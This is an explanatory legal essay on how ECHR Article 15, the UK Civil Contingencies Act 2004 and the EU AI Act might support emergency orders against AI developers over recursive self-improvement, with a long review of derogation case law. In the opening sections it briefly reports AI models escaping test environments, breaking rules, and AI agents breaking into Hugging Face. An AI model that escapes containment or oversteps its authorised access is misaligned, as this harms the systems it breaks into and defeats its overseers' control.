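# Emergency definitions and proportionality tests in UK and European law applied to AI

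## The three legal tests and the evidence they would have to judge

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that artificial intelligence (AI) might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He was drawing on a letter written to him the day before by the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), the government body that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the passage he read out, in which AISI staff say they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could grow faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

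The government's response was mostly political. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists a new Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham, a plan to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and a request that AI companies be open about what they know. The government also promised a cyber security bill and money for testing and cyber defence. None of these steps used an emergency power, and none would compel an AI developer to slow down.

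A government might want to go further on the same advice and order a company to pause training a model or take one off the market. What it could do in Europe would depend mostly on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and the EU AI Act. The first two were written well before modern AI. No known court judgment or government decision settles how any of the three applies to AI that speeds up its own development, so any answer is an inference from their wording and from older disputes about matters such as terrorism and disease.

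### Who may act, and against whom

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a treaty in which states promise to secure certain rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. Article 15 lets a national government suspend some of those promises during an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), a guide from the European Court of Human Rights, which supervises the treaty, quotes the conditions. There must be war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the measures must be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". A few protections, including the ban on torture, can never be suspended. A derogation can weaken the protection of anyone whose rights the emergency measures affect, including companies. Article 15 only relaxes limits set by human rights law, so the government still needs a national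 law that permits the order it wants to give.

In the UK that national law could be Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (the 2004 Act). It lets the Crown, or a senior minister if waiting for the Crown would take too long, make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. In outline, the trigger is an event or situation that has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and that threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to the country's security. Emergency regulations can bind an AI company with a London office as readily as a water company, but they offer no practical way to stop a training run in an American data centre.

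The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a product and safety law that involves no declaration of emergency. Some of its rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The most capable of these carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a danger that could significantly affect the EU's market or public and spread at scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies these rules to the companies that provide the models, working through its AI Office. *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate", without anyone having to find that the life of a nation is in danger. It may ask for mitigation when an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", and it may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall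 a model.

### How the three bodies of law fit together

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and has its own court in Strasbourg. The UK and all 27 EU member states are parties to the Convention, and the UK remained one when it left the EU in 2020. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives the Convention effect in the UK, so people and companies can rely on its rights in British courts.

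A UK court can strike down emergency regulations made under the 2004 Act if they breach Convention rights, unless the government has validly derogated from the right in question under Article 15. A government might well never need to derogate, because the Convention already allows proportionate restrictions on property and free expression. An order to an AI company would be more likely to affect those rights than, say, the right to liberty, which governments have much less scope to restrict.

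The AI Act does not bind the UK and gives UK ministers no powers. But a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with the Act wherever the company is based, so the Act can apply to models that Google DeepMind in London, or OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, sell in the EU. The Commission must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which overlaps heavily with the Convention. A company that contests a Commission decision goes to the EU's courts in Luxembourg rather than to Strasbourg. If an EU member state used national emergency law against an AI developer, the state would have to comply with both the Convention and EU law.

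Many of the leading developers are American, and the US government has shown little interest in restraint. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with the position of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. For a European authority that wants to compel an American developer, access to the EU market probably provides more leverage than UK emergency law. That leverage may come late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some of those models may never go on sale, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia's summary of the AISI letter.

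### Trigger, standard of evidence, proportionality and review

People arguing about emergency law tend to mix up four different matters. These matters are easier to separate in a simpler case, such as a hypothetical law that lets a mayor evacuate a valley when a flood threatens.

The *trigger* is the situation that must exist before the power can be used. For the mayor it is a threatened flood, and a threatened strike would not qualify. The *standard of evidence* is how sure the mayor must be that the trigger exists. A reasonable suspicion might be enough, or the law might demand something near certainty. Legislators can set the seriousness of the trigger and the required certainty independently. They can write a trigger that only a catastrophe would meet but accept modest evidence that the catastrophe is coming, or insist on proof of a much less serious trigger.

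*Proportionality* limits how far a measure may go once the authority is allowed to use the power. The measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not do harm that outweighs what it protects. If clearing one street for a night would be enough, a mayor should not clear the whole valley for a month. *Review* is a check by somebody else, usually afterwards, such as a council that can cancel the order or a judge who can declare it unlawful.

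All four appear in the European laws, though seldom under separate headings. In Article 15, the trigger is a threat to the life of the nation, and "strictly required" is a rule of proportionality. The article contains no express standard of evidence, so judges have to work one out. The 2004 Act sets one by requiring whoever makes the regulations to be "satisfied" that the statutory conditions hold. In the AI Act, the phrase "serious and substantiated concern" contains both the trigger and the standard. A concern is less than a finding, but "substantiated" means that some evidence must support it.

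In AISI's sentence, the possible harm is relevant to the trigger, and "highly uncertain" is relevant to the standard of evidence. Uncertain advice can sometimes support the use of an emergency power, because some standards tolerate considerable doubt. But even a grave danger does not by itself make every power available.

Doubt matters again in the proportionality test. A government worried about what is happening in AI laboratories could issue a range of orders, from a demand for test results to a ban on training. Evidence too weak to justify closing a laboratory might well justify demanding test results, which burdens the company much less and would also reduce the doubt.

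The three regimes differ most plainly in who reviews a measure and how soon. A state that derogates must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe informed of its measures and its reasons, and the Strasbourg court may rule on them, typically years later. The 2004 Act has provisions on duration and parliamentary scrutiny, so MPs can end emergency regulations before they expire. The EU's courts review Commission decisions under the AI Act, which takes as long as litigation usually does. Speed matters a great deal to a company ordered to stop work, since a judgment in its favour three years later would not restore its place in a fast-moving industry.

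### Evidence about a rate of change

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. It is called recursive because each new system helps to build its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, emphasises this loop in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, where a system improves its own design, training or code and the improved version makes further improvements. The Prime Minister's office stressed the lack of human involvement. The same laboratory can meet one description but not the other. The institute's researchers consider the property to be "now emerging in tangible ways" inside the leading companies, because AI already automates parts of their work. But if the test is whether humans have largely dropped out of the process, then on the same facts recursive self-improvement has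 not happened yet.

How to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI development is therefore an open question, which Krystal Jackson addresses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the same institute. Software engineers have long used software to write better software. When a company's staff work twice as fast with AI tools, people still choose the goals and judge the results, and the gains may run out when computing power or fresh training data becomes scarce.

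In the meantime, a government would have to rely on acceleration evidence. This consists of measurements, developers' reports, incidents and expert judgements which suggest that AI is speeding up AI development, but do not prove that the process sustains itself. Examples include a company's estimate of how much of its research its own models carry out, a report of AI agents breaking out of a test environment, and a researcher's stated odds of disaster.

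Evidence of acceleration fits badly with a legal trigger, as Burnham's own appearance before the committee shows. In the same session he described a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits, which he said AI tools had enabled. The attack had forced the department to take services offline. The language of emergency law fits events like this, which have a victim and visible damage. Acceleration is a trend, and to infer serious damage from it, an official has to believe that the trend will continue, that it will turn into a loop that no longer needs people, that the resulting systems will escape effective oversight, and that they will then do harm on a national scale. A reasonable person could accept the first of these claims and doubt the last.

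The harm is therefore inferred. When the heads of the leading American laboratories called for a slower pace in September, TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reported no major instance of AI intentionally harming people, but it did report that models had escaped testing environments and broken rules. Those incidents make the step about oversight easier to believe, but they provide much less evidence about whether development has become a self-sustaining loop.

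The law can accept inference from a rate. The mayor in the valley may order people out because the river gauge is climbing, long before any house is wet. The gauge is good evidence because records of past floods let a hydrologist say how often a rise of that speed floods the streets. Recursive self-improvement has no such record, so nobody can check a forecast against earlier cases. The House of Lords Library, a research service for members of the upper chamber, describes high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of incidents in which humans lose control of AI. If nobody can estimate the likelihood, a minister will struggle to meet a demanding standard of evidence. If the nature of the harm is unknown, it is hard to say what a measure must prevent, and so whether it goes too far. Doubt about timing makes it hard to apply any law that requires an emergency to be close at hand.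 TimesLIVE found that some AI executives place recursive self-improvement three to five years away, which may be too far off to count as "about to" happen.

AISI's letter also discussed safety techniques. The institute found "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In a licensing scheme, such as the one for medicines, that lack of evidence would count against the company, which has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Under an emergency power, the government normally has to show that there is a danger, and an absence of proof that AI is safe is not enough by itself to do that.

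Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from prominent AI researchers that the chance to intervene could pass once the process starts. A mayor can still evacuate a valley after flooding has begun, but a government that waited until recursive self-improvement was beyond doubt might issue an order that no longer had any effect. This argument is strong, but it could be made about any imaginable, irreversible catastrophe, and triggers exist partly to stop governments from taking exceptional powers because of catastrophes they have only imagined.

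Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that an emergency order would restrain. Inc. Russia notes that a considerable share of the figures in AISI's letter rests on developers' internal estimates. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ask the government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

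## A threat to the life of the nation: Article 15 from 1950 to 2009

Governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, when much of the continent had recently emerged from war and occupation. They accepted that a state in grave danger might have to suspend, or "derogate from", some rights, and they used Article 15 to limit how far it could go. Most of the disputes that followed concerned terrorism, and suspects detained without trial usually brought them. Their cases are still the main source of law on how serious and how close a danger must be before a European state may derogate.

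### The text of the article

The drafters took Article 15 from an early draft of the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) divides the article's first paragraph into three conditions. There must be a threat to the life of the nation, the state's measures must be "strictly required" by the exigencies, or pressing needs, of the situation, and the measures must not conflict with the state's other duties under international law. The article also names "war" as a trigger, but the Court has never had to define it because serious violence short of war is likely to count as a public emergency.

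The second paragraph of Article 15 lists the rights a state can never suspend. These are the bans on torture and slavery, the right to life (except for deaths caused by lawful acts of war), and the rule that nobody may be punished for something that was not a crime when they did it. Later protocols to the Convention add the abolition of the death penalty and the rule against trying a person twice for the same offence.

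The third paragraph requires the state to notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe of its measures and to say when they end. The notice makes the derogation public and alerts the other member states. The article sets no deadline for the notice. The Court accepted one that Ireland sent twelve days after its measures took effect. In the 1950s, the Convention's supervisors told the United Kingdom that three months was too long. A state that gives no official and public notice cannot rely on Article 15.

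A government can file a notice of derogation without admitting that its measures would otherwise breach the Convention. Governments usually write that their measures "may" involve a derogation. The Court first asks whether the measure would have been lawful without the derogation, and it examines whether the derogation was valid only if the answer is no.

### Lawless and the Greek colonels

The Court first interpreted these words in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Lawless was a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an illegal armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The Irish government held him in a military camp from July to December 1957 without bringing him before a judge. He could have gained his release by promising to obey the law and avoid banned activities, but he chose to challenge the derogation.

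He lost, although the Court held that it must determine for itself whether the conditions of Article 15 exist, rather than accept the government's word. It defined a public emergency as an "exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". Ireland met this definition because a secret army was using violence on Irish territory, the same army was damaging relations with the United Kingdom by attacking targets across the border, and there had been a "steady and alarming increase" in terrorist activity from the autumn of 1956 to the middle of 1957. A deadly ambush near the border in early July 1957, days before a politically sensitive anniversary, persuaded the judges that the danger was imminent.

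These facts fall some way short of showing a nation in peril. The Court acknowledged that Ireland's public institutions were working more or less normally. It asked only whether the government had "reasonably deduced" an emergency from the facts taken together, not whether the Court would have found one itself. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the House of Lords case *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), later called the violence "very low-level". He suspected that the Court had been influenced by how easily Lawless could have gone free.

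*Lawless* matters to any government worried about a trend because one of Ireland's three facts was the rate at which attacks were increasing, though those attacks had already taken place.

Eight years later Greece became the first state to fail the test. Army officers overthrew the government on 21 April 1967, and the following month the new regime told the Secretary General that it had suspended rights in the country's constitution. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints alongside the Court until 1999 and had no connection with the EU's European Commission. Greece argued that no outside body could review how a revolutionary government kept itself in power. The Commission disagreed, and in its 1969 report it set out four characteristics of a public emergency.

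The danger must be actual or imminent, and its effects must involve the whole nation. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life. It must also be exceptional, meaning that the ordinary restrictions the Convention permits for safety, health and order are "plainly inadequate".

The word "imminent" does not appear in Article 15. Lord Hope, another judge in the 2004 case, traced it to the French text of *Lawless*. The English definition is in the present tense, which could suggest that the crisis must already have begun. When the Commission added "imminent", it accepted that a state may act before the harm occurs, but only if the harm is close.

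Greece's claim failed on the facts. The Commission found that the emergency the colonels described "did not exist in reality", in the words of a European Court of Human Rights factsheet. The regime had also reported some of its measures four months late and had not supplied copies of all of them. Its opponents disputed the emergency's existence in detail, which happened in few later cases. People detained in Northern Ireland and Turkey mostly conceded that there was an emergency and challenged the state's response. Strasbourg might therefore have rejected more claims of emergency if more applicants had disputed them. The European Court of Human Rights reports one more refusal, in 2021, when Armenia failed to show that demonstrations after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

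### Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey

Between August 1971 and December 1975, the authorities in Northern Ireland arrested and interned suspected terrorists without trial, and the United Kingdom sent six notices of derogation to cover these measures. The Irish government challenged them in Strasbourg. Neither government disputed the emergency, since the IRA's campaign had lasted for years and endangered lives and institutions. *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) became the leading case because of what the Court said about its own role.

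The Court reasoned that national authorities are better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and what measures would end it, because they are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". It left them a wide margin of appreciation, or room for their own judgement, on both questions, but kept the power to rule that a state had gone beyond what was strictly required.

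Two other passages affect how courts treat a government's predictions. The judges said they would assess measures by the conditions when the government took and applied them, without hindsight. They also said that a state would be "defenceless" if it had to provide every safeguard from the first day, so some could follow as the situation developed. Lord Walker, who also sat in the 2004 case, read these passages as approval of a precautionary approach to terrorism.

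The Court also relaxed one of the Commission's four criteria. Although the violence was concentrated in Northern Ireland, the Court accepted that a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the whole nation. It took the same view of south-eastern Turkey in *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996). Turkish forces had been fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed separatist group, since 1985. The conflict had killed almost 8,000 people, and ten of the region's eleven provinces were under emergency rule. Aksoy, detained in 1992 on suspicion of helping the PKK, did not deny that this was an emergency.

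The Court still ruled against Turkey, finding that the situation did not strictly require the authorities to hold Aksoy for at least fourteen days without bringing him before a judge. It described judicial control of detention as an essential protection against arbitrary treatment. Three years earlier, in *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom*, the Court had accepted police detentions of about four and six days in Northern Ireland, where there were better safeguards. In both cases the judges accepted the emergency quickly and examined the detention more closely. They asked whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether a court could practicably have supervised the detention, what other protections the detainee had, and whether the government kept the need for its powers under review.

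### The Belmarsh detentions

The most thorough examination of Article 15 by any national court arose from a problem in immigration law. The Home Secretary, the British minister responsible for security and immigration, could detain a foreigner for deportation, but only for as long as deportation reasonably took. In 1996 the Strasbourg court ruled in *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* that a state may never deport a person to a country where he faces a real risk of torture, however dangerous he may be. If a foreign terrorist suspect faced that risk at home, no other country would accept him, and prosecutors could not charge him, then the government had no lawful way to hold him.

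After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, ministers decided to create a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects. On 11 November the Home Secretary made an order announcing that the United Kingdom would derogate from Article 5 of the Convention, the right to liberty. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 became law on 14 December. Part 4 let the Home Secretary certify a foreigner whom he reasonably suspected of being a terrorist and whose presence he reasonably believed to be a risk to national security. He could then detain that person without charge or a fixed time limit. Parliament had to renew the power periodically, and a tribunal reviewed each certificate.

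Officials detained eight men five days after the Act passed. Over the next three years the Home Secretary certified 17 people, most of whom went to Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. Because the detention power was formally an immigration power, a detainee could leave whenever he found a country to take him, and lawyers called it "a prison with three walls". Two men left, for Morocco and France. Most of the others had nowhere to go without risking torture. The authorities moved one of them to a secure psychiatric hospital.

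Nine detainees challenged the derogation and the law behind it. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that could examine secret evidence, heard the case first. In July 2002 it found that there was an emergency but that the law discriminated against foreigners. The Court of Appeal reversed the finding on discrimination that October. The detainees then appealed to the House of Lords, whose senior judges formed the UK's highest court until 2009. An unusually large panel of nine judges heard the appeal and gave judgment on 16 December 2004.

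### Whether there was an emergency

The detainees argued that the danger was not imminent, and they quoted the government's own statements. In October 2001 the Home Secretary had told MPs that there was "no immediate intelligence pointing to a specific threat" to the country. In March 2002 the government said it would be wrong to claim evidence of a particular threat. The detainees also argued that an emergency must be temporary, and officials would not say when this one might end. Lastly, they pointed out that of the 45 states then in the Council of Europe, only the United Kingdom had derogated from the right to liberty, and that Spain had not done so even after al-Qaeda's bombings in Madrid.

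They had support from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. It had reported in November 2001 that evidence of an emergency might exist, but that the Home Secretary had not shown the committee any. In 2004 it still thought the evidence before Parliament insufficient.

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, interpreted "imminent" differently. He argued that if a group had proved it could carry out an atrocity, wanted to do so, and might strike at any time without warning, the danger was imminent even though nobody knew the date. A government, he said, did not have to wait for a disaster before trying to prevent it. He added that Britain might reasonably take a graver view than its neighbours because of its alliance with the United States.

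In the leading opinion for the House of Lords, Lord Bingham found for the government on this point, though "not without misgiving". He explained that SIAC could properly reach its conclusion on the public evidence alone. Precedent also supported the government, since if Ireland could lawfully find an emergency in 1957, Britain could hardly be wrong to find one in the far more dangerous conditions of late 2001.

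Lord Bingham's last reason was that ministers had to predict what people around the world might do, when they might do it and what would follow. He contrasted such predictions with those of the moon's phases or "high water at London Bridge", which follow known regularities. Reasonable people can disagree about how others will behave, and the fact that a feared event never happens does not show that the forecast was unreasonable. If ministers erred, he thought, they ought to err on the side of safety. He placed the question near the political end of a spectrum from political to legal questions, and gave great weight to the judgement of ministers and Parliament.

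Lord Scott reached the same result, though he had "very great doubt" that the nation's life was under threat and recalled the faulty intelligence that had taken Britain into the Iraq war. He gave the Home Secretary the benefit of the doubt. Lord Rodger also hesitated before agreeing. Lord Walker was more comfortable, because he thought that uncertainty about where and how terrorists might strike made the emergency more serious. He saw no reason to set a high threshold when the government's response would have to be strictly proportionate anyway.

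Lord Hope alone distinguished between two emergencies. The threat of attack was itself an emergency and already existed, he said, but the different and worse emergency of an imminent attack had not arrived. The government could take only those measures that the present situation required, and could not justify them by "the situation that might arise at some unknown time in the future". On this reasoning, the threat of a remote catastrophe can justify emergency measures, but it does less to justify severe ones.

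A group of legal experts had tried to set a firmer limit in 1985. Their Siracusa Principles, a commentary on the equivalent clause in the UN Covenant, say that states may not impose emergency measures "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A credible threat with no known date or target is hard to distinguish from such an apprehension. The majority seems to have relied on what al-Qaeda had already done to distinguish the two.

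### Lord Hoffmann's contrary view

Lord Hoffmann alone held that there was no emergency of the kind Article 15 requires. He accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots and thought an attack like those in New York and Madrid was a real possibility, but he did not believe such an attack would threaten the life of the nation.

Lord Hoffmann argued that the "life" of a nation is a metaphor for the institutions and values that continue through the generations, which can survive even a terrible loss of life. In his view, the Spanish Armada threatened England's life as a nation because a Spanish victory would have replaced its institutions, and Nazi Germany posed the same kind of threat. Al-Qaeda could kill a great many people, but the country would still govern itself afterwards. He thought governments always have a duty to protect people from murder and must do so without abandoning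 constitutional freedoms. He concluded that laws like the 2001 Act were a more serious danger than terrorism to a nation that lived by its traditional laws.

Lord Hoffmann's reading gives the trigger a clear meaning and excludes ordinary dangers, however bloody, but it fits badly with the earlier cases. The IRA of 1957 had no prospect of overthrowing the Irish state, whose institutions were functioning more or less normally, and the Strasbourg court still found an emergency. Lord Hoffmann knew this and thought the European cases of little help. He said they showed only that Strasbourg left the decision to national authorities, so a British court had to decide for itself.

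His approach would not always make derogation harder. A danger that killed nobody at first but took control of a country from its elected government would meet his definition more easily than a bombing would.

### Whether the detention was strictly required

The government won on whether there was an emergency but lost the case by eight votes to one. Seven of the eight majority judges based their decision on the detention itself.

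The judges asked whether the government's aim was important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether detention was rationally connected to that aim, and whether it went further than necessary. The government had to prove its case on these questions. The Attorney General argued that ministers and Parliament should have as much latitude in choosing the response as in assessing the threat. Lord Bingham rejected this because Parliament itself, through the Human Rights Act 1998, had instructed the courts to decide whether public authorities had respected Convention rights.

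The damaging evidence came largely from the government's side. The tribunal had heard an intelligence estimate that more than a thousand people from the UK had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years. A committee of senior political figures under Lord Newton reported in December 2003 that nearly half of the people the authorities suspected of involvement in international terrorism were British. Part 4 did not apply to British suspects, whom the government dealt with by other means. The Home Office wrote in 2004 that a power to detain them would be "difficult to justify". The judges inferred that if the country could manage a British suspect without indefinite detention, it could presumably manage a foreigner who posed the same threat.

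The detainees' freedom to leave the country further weakened the government's case. Lord Bingham found it hard to understand how ministers could believe that a man could gravely harm Britain and yet let him go to France, where he could continue his plans. Less severe methods were available. When SIAC released one detainee on bail, it required him to wear an electronic tag, stay indoors, telephone a security company five times a day and have no computer or mobile phone. The judges could not see why such conditions would fail to prevent terrorist activity.

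They concluded that the government had used an immigration power to deal with a security problem. The power did not cover British suspects and allowed foreign ones to leave, yet it imposed indefinite imprisonment on people who might have had no hostile plans against the country. It also broke Article 14 of the Convention, which forbids discrimination and from which the government had not derogated.

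Lord Walker dissented. He thought that interning British citizens, who could not choose to go abroad, would have been much more oppressive than holding foreigners who could. He was also impressed by the regular reviews and the small number of people detained. His argument shows a difficulty with the majority's reasoning, since a government might have responded to it by detaining British suspects too. Lord Rodger answered this by relying on the government's own view that detaining British suspects could not be justified.

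The House of Lords cancelled the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. Neither step freed the detainees, because a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the response was up to ministers and Parliament. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the power with control orders, which restricted suspects' lives outside prison and could also apply to British citizens.

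### The Strasbourg judgment of 2009

Eleven of the detainees took their case to Strasbourg, where they argued again that there had been no emergency. The Court's Grand Chamber, its largest panel, gave judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* in February 2009. It agreed with the House of Lords that there had been an emergency, and that the detentions had been disproportionate because they discriminated without justification between foreigners and citizens.

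The judgment contains the European Court of Human Rights' fullest account of imminence. No al-Qaeda attack had taken place in the United Kingdom when the government derogated, but the Court would not criticise the authorities for fearing that one was imminent. The Court's summary is that the requirement must not be so narrow that a state has to wait for disaster before dealing with it. Article 15 exists to protect people from future risks, so judges should look mainly at the facts the government knew when it derogated.

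Judges may also consider later facts. The Court noted the bombings and attempted bombings in London in July 2005, more than three years after the derogation. Lord Bingham had already said that a prediction is not unreasonable just because the predicted event does not happen. Together, these positions favour governments, because an attack will support the original prediction, while years without one will barely weaken it.

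The Court also declined to hold that an emergency must be short. In earlier cases on Northern Ireland, it had accepted one that lasted for decades. The UN Human Rights Committee had said in 2001 that derogating measures must be "of an exceptional and temporary nature", and the detainees had relied on this in London. In Strasbourg, the length of an emergency instead affects which measures are necessary.

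The Court accepted that there was an emergency, partly because all but one of the national judges had found the danger credible. That description is a little unfair to Lord Hoffmann, who accepted that the plots were credible but did not think they threatened the life of the nation. The Court also said it would depart from a country's highest court on whether measures were strictly required only if that court had misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion. This rule helped the detainees, because the House of Lords had already found that the measures were not strictly required.

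### What the courts accepted as evidence

Wherever the judges accepted that there was an emergency, the government could name an armed group that had already killed people. In Northern Ireland and Turkey the killing was still going on. In 2001 the killing had happened abroad, and the British government had to argue that the attack on New York showed a threat to London. Its public case consisted of two written assessments of the threat and two statements by Robert Whalley, a senior Home Office official. They described a network that had shown it could cause mass casualties, supporters in Britain who were willing and able to attack, links to recent plots, and preparations to use weapons of mass destruction.

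An identifiable enemy with known aims therefore linked past harm to future harm. Hostile intent is probably not essential, because Lord Hope thought that natural disasters could threaten the life of a nation. But none of these decisions upheld a derogation against a kind of harm that had never occurred anywhere.

No judge set a minimum probability. The question, much as in *Lawless*, was whether a responsible government could draw the inference it had drawn. SIAC saw the secret evidence, but the Court of Appeal did not, and the Attorney General chose not to show it to the House of Lords. Lord Bingham inferred that the secret material strengthened the public evidence without changing its character.

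Courts can be lenient about whether an emergency exists and strict about the measures taken in response, partly because judges have few means of testing a forecast about a secret organisation. They need no intelligence training to see that the law treats two similar suspects differently, or that a bail condition would serve the same purpose as imprisonment. Courts also regard protecting liberty as their own responsibility. Lord Hope contrasted it with social and economic policy, where opinions may reasonably differ and elected bodies should have more discretion. Judges would probably be less resistant to an emergency order that restricted a company's business than to one that put people in prison.

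Strasbourg defers to national authorities partly because it expects parliaments and national judges to have examined the measures closely. Lord Hope and Lord Rodger both concluded that a British court could not simply copy that deference, because then nobody would have examined the measures closely.

### The criticism that emergencies become permanent

Legal scholars, including Alan Greene and Stuart Wallace, have criticised this division of labour. They argue that courts allow emergencies to become entrenched when they rarely question whether an emergency exists. Exceptional powers can then become an ordinary part of government, with only the details of each measure open to challenge.

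The United Kingdom derogated over Northern Ireland in 1988, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights was still rejecting complaints about that derogation. The applicant in *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* argued that security had improved. The judges said that such a long period called for "special vigilance", but found that the threat of violence remained, though reduced, and dismissed the case without a full hearing. The derogation after 11 September could have followed the same course. In 2003 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, saw no prospect of a significant fall in the threat for at least five years, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights remarked that the government was describing a "near-permanent emergency".

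The usual reply is that ministers are better placed to judge danger. They receive the intelligence, have experts to interpret it and answer to voters if they get it wrong. If judges demanded firm proof of a future attack, they would often have to wait until it had begun. The courts also ruled against the Belmarsh detentions despite being lenient at the first stage, because they applied the second stage strictly.

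This reply is convincing for the first weeks of a crisis, when information is scarce and delay may cost lives. It is less convincing after several years, when a government has had time to put evidence before Parliament and find less drastic methods. The European Court of Human Rights has since recognised part of the problem. It reads Article 15 as requiring states to review continually whether they still need their emergency measures, and in a Turkish case in 2020 it held that the "strictly required" test becomes more demanding as an emergency loses intensity. That does little for people detained at the height of a threat. The Belmarsh detainees spent about three years in custody before the House of Lords ruled in their favour, and the Strasbourg court did so more than seven years after the first detentions.

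## The Civil Contingencies Act 2004: definition, conditions and limits

Part 2 of the 2004 Act lets ministers make emergency law before Parliament votes on it, whereas the law behind the Belmarsh detentions went through Parliament before ministers could use it. No government has used the Part 2 power, so no judge has had to rule on regulations made under it. Lawyers have to work out its reach from the Act's wording, the government's explanatory notes and what ministers told Parliament while the bill was passing. The notes are not law, though courts may consult them for background. Judges normally rely on a minister's statement only when the statute is ambiguous and the statement is clear.

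### Replacing the Emergency Powers Act 1920

Parliament designed the older law, the 1920 Act, mainly for large strikes. It let the monarch proclaim an emergency over events that would deprive much of the community of "the essentials of life". MPs discussed that phrase at length in the committee that examined the new bill, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2004). Governments last used the 1920 Act in the 1970s, when industrial action cut energy supplies.

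Several crises then showed that the 1920 Act was outdated. Hauliers and farmers blockaded fuel depots in September 2000, severe floods followed that autumn, and foot-and-mouth disease spread through livestock in 2001. The Act did not treat health services as essential, because it predated the National Health Service by decades, and its drafters knew nothing of electronic networks. In June 2003 the government published a draft bill. Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, gives the bill's aim as a "single framework" for civil protection, with modernised powers for the most serious emergencies. Part 1 dealt with planning by councils and emergency services, and Part 2 contained the emergency powers.

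The government narrowed Part 2 considerably after criticism in Parliament. The draft had covered threats to "political, administrative and economic stability", which might have included a banking scare or a wave of protests. An opposition peer recalled in Hansard (2004) that the government removed those words on the advice of a joint committee of MPs and peers. The committee also questioned a definition that mentioned a serious threat but no damage, and ministers added "serious damage" in response.

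The House of Lords also got ministers to give up a power to declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular event counted as an emergency, and to agree that emergency regulations could never amend the Human Rights Act. Whoever makes emergency regulations must also state that the regulations are compatible with Convention rights. Hansard's *Emergency Powers Committee* shows that the government proposed this requirement after Parliament's human rights committee had criticised the bill.

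### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 of the current text, *Part 2 Emergency powers*, defines three kinds of emergency. The widest is "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare" in the United Kingdom, in one of its four nations or in an English region. The second is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment in any of these areas, but only through contamination with biological, chemical or radioactive matter or through harm to plant or animal life. The third is war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security.

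A threat to human welfare counts "only if it involves, causes or may cause" at least one of eight harms: loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) describe this list as exhaustive. It includes neither economic decline nor loss of human control over a technology. A minister who feared either would have to explain how it might kill people, stop payments or lead to some other listed harm.

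Damage of a kind on the list counts only if it is also serious. One MP asked about the Sobig computer virus, which disrupted the internet in August 2003 and, by one newspaper's estimate, did $14.6 billion of economic damage worldwide. Fiona Mactaggart, the Home Office minister handling the bill in committee, replied that Sobig would not have qualified because it posed no serious threat to human welfare, according to TheyWorkForYou. On her account, very large economic losses are not enough to make an event an emergency.

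Ministers gave examples of the scale they had in mind. Baroness Scotland, who spoke for the government in the Lords, said a power cut affecting a few hundred people would not count as an emergency, but a long one across an area housing millions might. Mactaggart's benchmark was the 1953 flood, which killed 307 people and made 30,000 homeless. She said even a flood on that scale would not necessarily lead to emergency regulations if ordinary law could deal with it.

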